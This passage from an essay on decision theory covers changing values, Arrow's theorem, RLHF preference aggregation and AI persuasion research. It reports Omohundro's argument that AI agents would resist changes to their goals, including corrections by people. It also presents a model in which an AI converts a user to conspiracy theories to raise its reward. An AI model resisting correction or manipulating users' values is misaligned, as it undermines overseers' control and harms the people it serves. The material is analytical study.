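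The exclusion also has a surprising result, which Pettigrew (2022) illustrates in *Nudging for changing selves* with an unhappy parent. Before deciding, the man values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he stays childless, those values won't change. If he becomes a parent, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He therefore prefers parenthood now and will still prefer it later, whichever he chooses. But with three quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and childlessness is worth 120, so under the rule he should stay childless.

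This seems right, because a mild regret in a life he values highly is better than no regret in a life he hardly values. It also shows why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument, as Elizabeth Harman has pointed out. Parents who love a seriously ill child may be glad that they had this child rather than a different, healthier one. But a woman who could avoid the illness by waiting three months to conceive still has good reason to wait.

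The weighted sum can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he considers adopting a child called Sophie, and what he wants her to be like changes as he learns whether she is an introvert. If he lists only "adopt" and "don't adopt", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he divides the outcomes by Sophie's temperament, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. He answers that people should describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of their past, present or possible future selves would care about. That removes the ambiguity in principle, but if Paul is right, people facing a transformative experience don't yet know everything their future selves might care about.

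### Where the weights come from

In the example, the woman's decision depends entirely on α. Pettigrew thinks a few duties limit the weights but don't determine them. A person normally owes every one of her selves some weight, because she is choosing for all of them. She may owe more to a future self who will bear most of the consequences, or to a past self who made sacrifices for her. For instance, a violinist who practised four hours a day as a girl might owe her younger self some influence over whether to give up music. However, a person owes nothing to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent.

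Within these limits she may favour the selves she feels close to. Parfit thought that a person's concern for her future could reasonably depend on how strongly memories, beliefs and character connect her with it. On this view, the more motherhood would change the woman, the less weight she needs to give to the mother she would become, so her present values count most in the choices that would change her most.

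Equal weights would look less arbitrary, but they can make a decision depend oddly on age. Suppose the woman expects to live to eighty, her past selves agreed with her present one, and every year of her life counts the same. At thirty-five, parenthood is worth (35 × 3 + 45 × 9)/80, or about 6.4, so she should have the child. At forty-five it is worth (45 × 3 + 35 × 9)/80, or about 5.6, so she should not. Her values are the same at both ages, and only the number of years she has already spent with them differs. Pettigrew's objection to equal weights is that people would feel alienated from their own decisions if selves they barely recognise had as much say as their present selves.

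Unequal weights have a drawback too. If a police recruit always gives most weight to her present self, she may prefer a post with some independence in her first week, and one with less after she absorbs her colleagues' values. Someone could charge her for each switch, as the friend did with the theatre tickets. Pettigrew accepts this because he has already argued that a person can be rational but still exploitable.

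### Comparing one self with another

The rule also requires the utilities of different selves to be measured on a single scale. Each self's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has an arbitrary unit and zero point, so the mother's 9 could equally be a 6. Parenthood would then be worth 3α + 6(1 − α), which is never more than 6, and the woman would stay childless whatever weights she chose.

One way to make different selves' values comparable is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that people would then count as better off after imagining something horrible. Suppose a man's worst imaginable outcome is at 0 on some scale, lemon ice cream is at 5 and his best outcome is at 10, so the ice cream scores 0.5. If he then imagines something as bad as −10, the ice cream's score rises to 15/20, or 0.75, though he enjoys it no more than before.

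Another remedy is to find two things that matter as much to the mother as they did to her younger self, perhaps chocolate and lemon ice cream, and use them to align the two utility scales. But basic utilities are assigned to fully described outcomes, each of which specifies whether she has a child. A devoted mother may value every outcome that includes her child more than she used to and every other outcome less, so there would be no outcomes of unchanged value with which to align the scales.

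Pettigrew's own proposal is to match intervals. If some difference between two outcomes matters as much to the mother as another difference mattered to her before she had the child, the two functions can share a unit. In this example they must also share a zero, because the mother judges only one of the two outcomes. If her whole scale moved up by 1, parenthood would be worth 10 − 7α, and the woman should have the child whenever α is below 4/7 instead of 1/2. So someone also has to judge that a whole life is about as good for one self as another life is for the other. People make rough judgements of this kind about their own past, as when someone says she was happier as a student. These judgements are rarely precise enough to settle a close decision, and nobody can make them from memory for a self who doesn't exist yet.

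### Sour grapes

If later selves count, a person might seem able to justify anything by arranging to like it. Suppose a man's present self gives a tedious job a score of 0, but a pill would make him adore it and give it 100. Even with nine tenths of the weight on his present self, the job scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 overall, which beats a job that both selves score at 6. If scores were capped at 10, the tedious job would score only 1 overall, and it would beat the other job only if his present self had less than two fifths of the weight. The result therefore depends heavily on how the selves' scales are compared, which is the shakiest part of the method.

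In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster studied people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox doesn't know why his taste has changed. He also distinguished it from learning, and suggested a partial test. If someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city, he probably learned something about it if he still prefers it after he has to go back. If he prefers the country again as soon as he returns, he was probably only adapting.

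The test is useful for choosing a job or a town but of little use for deciding whether to become a parent, because nobody can return to being childless to see whether the preference lasts. It can also miss deep adaptation, since someone who has lived under tight restrictions for decades may still distrust freedom after gaining it.

Pettigrew's rule allows a person to ignore future selves with abhorrent values, but adoring a tedious job isn't abhorrent. To rule out a pill that would make a man adore such a job, we have to say that his later enthusiasm counts for less because of how he got it, or because the job isn't worth adoring. Either answer uses a standard that isn't in any of his utility functions. An AI assistant that could make its user easier to please would raise the same problem.

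### Acting on a reason one doesn't yet grasp

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values gradually and through their own efforts, so it is misleading to picture a choice between two finished sets of values. For example, a student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth more than she can yet hear in it. She can't give the music's value as her reason, since she doesn't fully grasp it. She may want a good grade, but that alone would give her no reason to keep listening after the exam. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning that she acts on a partial understanding of a value and expects to see what the effort was for once she understands it more fully.

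Unlike Stigler and Becker's music lover, Callard's student is trying to change what she values. Pettigrew could assign utilities to the student's present and future selves, but this would leave out her belief that her later self will hear something in the music that she doesn't hear now. She defers to her later self because of that belief, and she wouldn't defer in the same way to a self who had taken a pill to love elevator music.

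On Callard's account, the woman unsure about motherhood can do more than pick a weight. She can look after a friend's children and try to see what their parents see in them. If she still doesn't see it after a year, she has learned something without committing herself. This advice works best for values that people can approach in stages, and having a child still involves a step she can't take back.

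Callard's account is weaker on which aspirations are sound. A cult recruit may also believe he is slowly learning to see something, and his later self will agree that he has. To say that the student is learning and the recruit is not, we have to hold that music has a value and the cult's teaching doesn't, whatever either of them comes to think. Someone who believes values are only preferences can't say this. The account is also little help to the nobleman, who expected to lose a value he already understood.

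### Why an agent might protect its goals

The young nobleman judged the future by his present goals alone, which amounts to giving his present self all the weight. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most advanced AI systems would behave like him. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent ranks possible futures by its present goals.
2. In each future, it will act on whatever goals it has then.
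3. A future in which it has different goals will therefore usually contain less of what it now wants.
4. So it has a reason to prevent its goals from changing.

Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and faces a change that would make it enjoy burning them. To have a reason to resist, the agent only needs to care about books and predict that its altered self would burn them. It doesn't need to fear change or care about its identity. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that gains by making its threats credible, but the argument is hard to fault if its first step is true.

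Changing the first step can go wrong too. An agent that wanted only to satisfy its goals, whatever they happened to be, would have no reason to keep its current ones and would do best to adopt trivially easy ones, like the man with the pill. Giving some weight to later goals makes the agent less rigid, but it would again have a reason to rewrite itself if those goals could produce large enough utilities.

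An agent could also have a preferential gap between keeping its goals and letting people revise them. It would then have no preference that gave it a reason to resist revision, but it would be equally unconcerned if the revision were careless or malicious.

Uncertainty about which goals are right is a better reason for openness. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its present goals are right and a 40% chance that a rival set is. Acting on the right goals is worth 10, and acting on the wrong ones is worth 0. If the agent keeps its present goals, the expected value is 6. If an inquiry would reveal which set is right, and the agent would then adopt that set, the expected value is 10, so the agent should be willing to give up anything worth less than 4 for the inquiry. An agent that was certain of its goals would expect 10 either way, so it would have no reason to give up anything.

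This agent learns about its goals as the commuter learns about the weather. Its wish to act on the right goals never changes, and everything else changes through learning, so a defender of fixed preferences could accept the arrangement. The weakness is that the agent will accept only revisions it regards as evidence. If it thinks the people correcting it are mistaken, it has as much reason to resist them as Omohundro's agent had.

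To accept a correction it disagrees with, an agent must also care about how its goals change. A defeated president may think his successor's policies are worse and still hand over power, because he values elections more than winning this one. An agent with such a preference would still protect the procedure, and the agent's designers would have to decide which procedures deserve that protection. Similarly, the nobleman could have asked his wife to consent if she thought he had changed his mind for good reasons, instead of making her promise never to consent.

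## Combining plural and changing values

A woman has three job offers, and she cares about security, novelty and helping others. Each value gives a different ranking of the jobs.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Civil service | Newspaper | Charity |
| Novelty | Newspaper | Charity | Civil service |
| Helping others | Charity | Civil service | Newspaper |

Suppose she prefers whichever of two jobs is better on more of her values. She then prefers the civil service to the newspaper because of security and helping others, the newspaper to the charity because of security and novelty, and the charity to the civil service because of novelty and helping others. Her preferences run in a circle, like those of the academic who kept paying the dean, although her ranking of the jobs on each value is consistent.

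The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the difficulty.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

Arrow asked how to turn several people's rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet. If we treat each of a person's values as a voter with only a ranking, they become:

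- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings the values give.
- Ordering: the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- Unanimity: if x is better than y on every value, x is better overall.
- No dictator: no single value decides every comparison in which it favours one option.
- Independence: the overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each value ranks x and y.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and finitely many voters, no procedure meets all five conditions. Counting the values on each side violates the ordering condition. A man who always puts honesty before money has an orderly ranking, but only because honesty alone determines the order, which violates the condition against dictatorship.

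The mathematician Kenneth May thought that a person's preferences sometimes run in circles for this reason. His evidence in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) came partly from 62 college students who chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who always picked the partner who was better on two of the three criteria would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

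Seventeen students chose in this circle, and none in the opposite one. Random answers would have put about a quarter of the students in a circle, but about half of those circles would have run in the opposite direction. Still, a student who was nearly indifferent between two partners might have answered differently on another day, and psychologists dispute whether experiments like this reveal stable circular preferences. May concluded that utility theory can't approximate people's preferences in many economic situations. That is too strong a claim about his own students, since the other 45 ranked the partners in a consistent order.

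The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that Arrow's theorem applies to moral values. Arrow needed a procedure for every possible set of rankings because people might want anything. Hurley argued that a value such as kindness can rank a given set of acts in only one way, whereas a person's ranking can change. A person therefore needs a procedure only for the rankings her values actually give. This is a good reply if the meaning of each value is settled, but it is weaker for a value such as privacy, whose meaning shifts with new technology.

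Other theorems need only one set of rankings. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires a person to decide two comparisons the same way if her values divide in the same way over both. She can reasonably reject this requirement because rankings omit the size of the differences between options. In two comparisons between jobs, security may favour one job and novelty the other both times, but the difference in security may be huge in one comparison and trivial in the other.

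### What comparable scores require

Suppose the woman scores each job out of ten on each value, and the scores agree with her rankings.

| Job | Security | Novelty | Helping others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Newspaper | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Charity | 2 | 7 | 10 | 19 |

The totals put the charity first and produce no circle. But if she doubles every security score, the totals become 26, 24 and 21, and the civil service comes first. An interval scale permits this doubling, so she also needs to know how much security is worth one unit of novelty. Amartya Sen proved more generally that measuring how strongly each voter prefers one option to another doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare those strengths between voters.

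She could rank the jobs without numbers by grading each one "good", "fair" or "poor" on each value and comparing their middle grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this procedure meets suitably restated versions of all five conditions, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had excluded the possibility of grading. But "good" has to mean the same for security as for helping others. If each value can have its own threshold for "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

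Someone who can't compare her values in this way, like the lawyer-clarinettist, would have to leave all three jobs unranked, because no job beats another on every value.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding people's utilities together. His theorem assumes that every person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that if everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does the group. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

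U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

To see why other formulas fail, suppose a planner scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off. She can give two people a utility of 0.4 each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 1 and who gets 0. Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But one person gets 0 however the coin lands, so the planner scores the toss at 0 and imposes the option both like less. She could avoid this by applying her rule to their expected utilities, but then her own preferences would violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

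The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal because an impartial person should choose as if she had the same chance of being anyone. But equal weights mean nothing until someone has compared the units of different people's utilities, as with the woman's scores for security and novelty.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities. Suppose a town is considering a bypass that would bring either more trade or more quiet. Ana, a shopkeeper, values trade at 10 and quiet at 0, and thinks trade is 80% likely. Ben values quiet at 10 and trade at 0, and thinks quiet is 80% likely. Each expects the bypass to be worth 8 and values having no bypass at 6, so both want it. But if the town averages their utilities, the bypass is worth 5 whichever outcome occurs. That is less than 6, so the town should reject what both of them want.

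In a paper written in 1997, Mongin (2017) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" because the differences in what people want and what they believe happen to cancel out. Giving people unequal weights could still lead the group to choose the bypass, but there is no general remedy. As Nakamura (2025) recounts, Mongin and others proved that when people's beliefs differ, a group that follows expected utility theory and respects every unanimous preference must have a dictator.

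The usual response is to respect fewer unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the group to follow unanimity only when it doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs. The group's utilities and probabilities can then each be weighted sums of the individual ones. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that some single belief could justify everyone's preference. No belief could do this for the bypass, since Ana would need the chance of more trade to be above 60% and Ben would need it to be below 40%. Gilboa and his coauthors defend the restriction by arguing that beliefs can be wrong but tastes can't. Anyone who agrees with Dewey that people can also be mistaken about what they value would need a further restriction.

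A person's successive selves can disagree about probabilities too. Pettigrew's weighted sum of selves avoids this difficulty by using only the present self's beliefs.

### How RLHF handles disagreement

Developers who fit one reward function to many people's comparisons are also combining those people's values, whether or not they have chosen a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula in effect applies the Borda count rule, which ranks each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. This result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function that can give any answer any score.

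Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The same majority prefers A to both B and C, but B has the highest count. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these rewards, the formula predicts that 42% of people will choose A over B, but 60% do.

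Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The order of A and B therefore depends on C, which nobody prefers to B, and this violates Arrow's independence condition. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and their favourite wins. Paid raters may have little reason to lie, but an organised group of users with a political cause might.

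Putting B first could be right, since A is the worst answer for 40% of people and B is nobody's worst. Whether that matters more than the majority's preference depends on how much better each group finds its favourite, which the comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant, most of whose users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. If each of the 80% from richer families lost 1 unit of utility from reading about grants and each of the other 20% gained 20, the average effect would be a gain of 3.2. If the 20% gained only 2 each, it would be a loss of 0.4. The comparisons would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons could get both right.

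The analysis applies to values as well as people. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that one widely used dataset mixed judgments of which answer was more helpful with judgments of which was more harmless. A reward function fitted to both combines the two values by the Borda count, even though no one decided how much harm a gain in helpfulness could justify.

### Later work on social choice and AI

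Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, as a voter. They build on a 2024 proof that if the reward function has to be linear, an answer that is worse on every principle can still get a higher reward. The Borda count never does this, so the problem comes from restricting the form of the function. If the function can't fit every comparison, the best overall fit may get a comparison wrong even when all the principles agree on it. They prove that this can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width.

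They also find that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and the differences are equally large. It may still contradict consistent majorities. These results show what can happen in constructed cases, not how often real reward models fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, with an algorithm that produces fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than the usual linear model.

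Even a perfect fit to majority preferences may give no ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true in general, because with three answers and random rankings, the chance levels off at about 9% however many annotators there are. Near-certainty must therefore depend on comparing many answers or on the kind of disagreement.

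Some newer methods choose a mixture of answers instead of ranking them. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture that no other answer beats more than half the time. For the woman's three jobs, it would give each job a one-third chance. For the three answers above, it would always give A, so the 40% would always get the answer they like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for proportional representation instead, which here would mean giving A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. That seems fair for matters of style, but less fair if A is a safe dose of a medicine and B is not.

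Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to maximize the result for the worst-off group, which requires comparing how well off different groups are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits such methods with making the rule for combining preferences more explicit. People can then debate the rule, though Arrow's theorem still applies if rankings are the only input.

### The moral graph

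Klingefjord and colleagues want to use more information than rankings provide. They object that voting and averaging leave out the situations in which a value applies and what people learn when they replace one value with another. Their moral graph records both. It links two values cards when most participants who judge the pair agree that one value is wiser than the other in a given context, such as advising someone in distress.

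By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if she no longer needs B there once she has learned to choose by A. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B with something else that matters. To collect these judgements, they had the language model GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser.

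They then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. If some participants judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A over B also count toward D's ranking, even if nobody compared D with B.

In the trial with 500 Americans, 97% of participants produced a values card, and the median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 links. When shown where their own value had ended up, 89% called its position fair. The researchers left out about 4% of cases because they could not reconcile the values, and they found only one small loop among the links.

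Finding only one circle is encouraging for questions as divisive as abortion, but 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, so the trial didn't test most possible circles. Arrow's theorem also applies to the graph. Its links come from majority votes, which can form circles, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the links in the one they found. PageRank also violates Arrow's independence condition, because new votes about a third value can reverse the order of two others.

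The best evidence that the votes track wisdom rather than popularity comes from the abortion question. Among 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As more participants voted, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. PageRank therefore promoted the most common value among people with relevant experience, although nobody had labelled them as experts. However, this is one value on one question, and most of the 60 conversations produced other values.

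The votes are harder to interpret because the researchers designed GPT-4's stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A story about someone who moves from trusting people to protecting herself could be just as persuasive as one about the opposite change. To test this, researchers could show each story to half the participants. If majorities called both changes wise, the votes would mostly reflect how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model and suggest using real people's accounts instead.

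Even votes that survived this test could reflect fashion. Most Americans today might agree that helping a child understand his choices is wiser than demanding obedience, while their great-grandparents might have agreed on the opposite. Repeating the trial in other countries would show which links depend on local opinion, but a link that holds everywhere could still be a mistake. The definition of "wiser" allows such mistakes, because a person who has become cynical may sincerely feel that she no longer needs trust.

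### Standards negotiated for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that AI systems should aim at anyone's combined preferences. They describe four theses behind what they call the preferentist approach to alignment:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and assess AI systems by this standard.
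- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as well as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first two theses, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that an agent can be rational without complete preferences. They reject the third because a person's preferences can conflict across contexts and can change without becoming better informed. The fourth has the same problems, and it also requires comparing different people's utilities, which is difficult. They also think no developer has an incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially.

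They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should help its user without harming others. They defend this partly with a case about copyright. Most users might say they would enjoy a system that generates copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably have a veto. Measuring enjoyment would not settle the dispute, which is also about what the system may do.

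Negotiation avoids Arrow's conclusion by giving up some of his conditions. The parties don't need to rank every possible standard, only to find one they can all accept. Restricting the system to one role may also exclude some of the preferences that produce circles. But if everyone has a veto and no standard is acceptable to all, the parties are left with whatever happens without an agreement. In practice, vetoes favour people who are content with things as they are. In a related result, Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure keeps Arrow's other conditions but allows ties that aren't transitive, it must give some person or group the power to block any strict collective preference.

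Bargaining theory offers a way to choose among several acceptable standards, for example when patients and insurers are negotiating one for a medical assistant. Under John Nash's rule, they would measure each side's gain from a standard relative to having no agreement, multiply the two gains, and choose the standard with the largest product.

| Standard | Patients' gain | Insurers' gain | Sum | Product |
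|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The rule selects Q. Doubling the patients' numbers would make the sums 9 and 7, in favour of P, but the products would be 8 and 12, still in favour of Q. Unlike a weighted sum, Nash's rule therefore doesn't require anyone to compare the parties' units. It does depend on what each party would have if talks failed, and a party with a better alternative gets more of what it wants. If patients had a free clinic worth 1.5 to them, their gains from P and Q would fall to 2.5 and 0.5, and the products would be 2.5 and 1.5, in favour of P.

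This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require a fair starting position, or standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone then has to judge what is fair or reasonable, and people with different values may judge differently. If actual negotiation fails, they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to. This saves time when the answer is fairly clear, for example that an assistant should not threaten its user's neighbours. When it isn't, whoever predicts the agreement still has to decide how to combine the parties' values, which was the original problem.

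They also suggest letting groups that can't agree run separate systems, as long as the systems impose little on outsiders. This works for a choice between a formal and an informal writing assistant, but not for the rules by which self-driving cars treat pedestrians, because pedestrians can't choose which group's cars they encounter.

### When the values move

Arrow's independence condition also restricts what happens when people change their minds. If nobody changes how they rank A and B, society's ranking of A and B must stay the same. In 1952 Ian Little objected that a society with new tastes has, so to speak, a new world and a new ranking, which need not correspond to the old one.

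The Borda count shows what can happen without that correspondence. Suppose the 60% who ranked A over B over C really do come to like C more than B. The averages are then the same as when they lied, and A overtakes B, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two answers is better. An observer who saw an AI system switch from B to A could easily think opinion had moved towards A. The developers couldn't tell from the comparisons whether people had changed their minds about C or were lying.

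Changes in values can also make them easier to combine. Suppose Papa Bear likes hot porridge, Mama Bear likes it cold, and Baby Bear likes it warm, and each likes porridge less the further it is from their favourite temperature. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, majority voting never produces a circle and the middle voter's favourite wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that discussion can bring people closer to this pattern, even when they still disagree about what is best. The woman with three job offers might similarly decide, after talking to people who do each job, that what she cares about is how much control she would have over her day.

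A system's results can also influence the values it combines later. Suppose an AI system always gives the top-ranked answer, and after each round a tenth of the people who favour the other leading answer adopt the whole ranking of the group that favours the answer given. Under the Borda count, the system starts with B. The share of people who prefer A to B falls from 60% to 54% and then to about 49%, so after two rounds a majority prefers B. Under majority rule, the system starts with A, and the share rises to 64% and then to about 68%. By then the Borda count would also put A first, because with these two rankings it does so when more than two thirds of people prefer A.

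Two developers who began with identical populations could therefore each cite majority support for the rule they chose. To find out how much of that support the system had created, they could show the same answers to similar people who had never used the system and ask them to compare.

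## What an AI system should serve when it can change what people value

An AI system can satisfy its users by providing what they already want or by changing their wants to match what it provides. Both can produce high satisfaction scores. How much developers should worry about the second depends partly on how much AI systems can change people's opinions and whether those changes also affect their values.

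### Experiments on persuasion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, configured to support one side. People who wrote with the assistant leaned towards its side in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The assistant didn't argue with them but only made one side easier to put into words, and a model could favour one side in this way by accident.

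AI systems can also persuade people in conversation. Thomas Costello and his colleagues found that personalised dialogues with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment by Francesco Salvi and his colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponents. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which newer models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

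The effects can last for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people use a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five, and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

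| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise low ratings (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Lower high ratings (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time anyway. This drift could explain the chatbot's apparent effect even though the average rating in the control condition hardly moved, because that average combined high and low ratings, whose drifts would mostly have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Randomizing the direction of the chatbot's push would have avoided the problem.

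### From opinions to values

Someone who decides that social media harms society may value friendship as much as before and have changed only her view of what threatens it. That would be a change in a derived preference, like the commuter's switch to the bus. The moral ratings can be read the same way, since a participant who becomes more lenient towards the manager may only have imagined the relative's circumstances differently. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, which suggests a narrow change. A better test, in line with Bowles's standard, would measure whether the leniency carries over to acts that participants never discussed with the chatbot.

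Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas in turn, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, three quarters first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed text based on the same models' answers. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

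Each person's score was their average rating for personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus their average rating for social values (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

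Centring can't have created this result, because subtracting one average from the other cancels its effect. But the shift faded so quickly that it looks more like a change in what was salient, in Dietrich and List's sense, than in what people care about. It could still affect a decision made that afternoon, such as whether to accept a job offer.

There is good evidence that AI systems change opinions, and some evidence that they change particular moral judgements for a couple of weeks. Only one of these experiments measured values directly, and it found a brief shift. None followed people through months of daily use, when a lasting change in values would be most likely.

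### A person who is part of the problem

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a formal model of what happens if an AI system can change the people it serves. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′.

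Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her values, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same step differently when her cognitive state changes. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the state s.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state or stays in it.

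| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's reward | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob's reward | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the rewards Bob feels at each step. The first exposure gives a reward of −100, because Bob still has his original values when he judges it. By the second step his values have changed, so every later exposure gives +100.

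| Number of steps | Always show them | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, the AI does best by converting Bob. No one has programmed it to spread conspiracy theories, and it doesn't need to deceive anyone about its score, because Bob really is more satisfied. But no policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob. The original Bob would score three exposures at −300 and three steps of nothing at 30, while the converted Bob would score them at 300 and −300.

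Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and no way back to the first. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than was possible before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the gain accumulates at every step and eventually exceeds the one-time loss from converting the person.

Shortening the system's planning horizon would protect Bob, but it would also make clickbait more attractive, because a misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. A longer horizon would let the system account for that loss, but it would also allow slower kinds of manipulation.

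### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when its user can change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Invites manipulation |
| Final reward | The last self's, applied to every step | Converts him even if there is only one step | Invites manipulation |
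| Initial reward | The first self's, applied to every step | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he began that way | Locks values in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for improvements beyond his natural course, and can still manipulate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Permits almost nothing |
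| Myopic reward | The present self's, one step ahead | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he already is | Allows quick manipulation and weakens the system |
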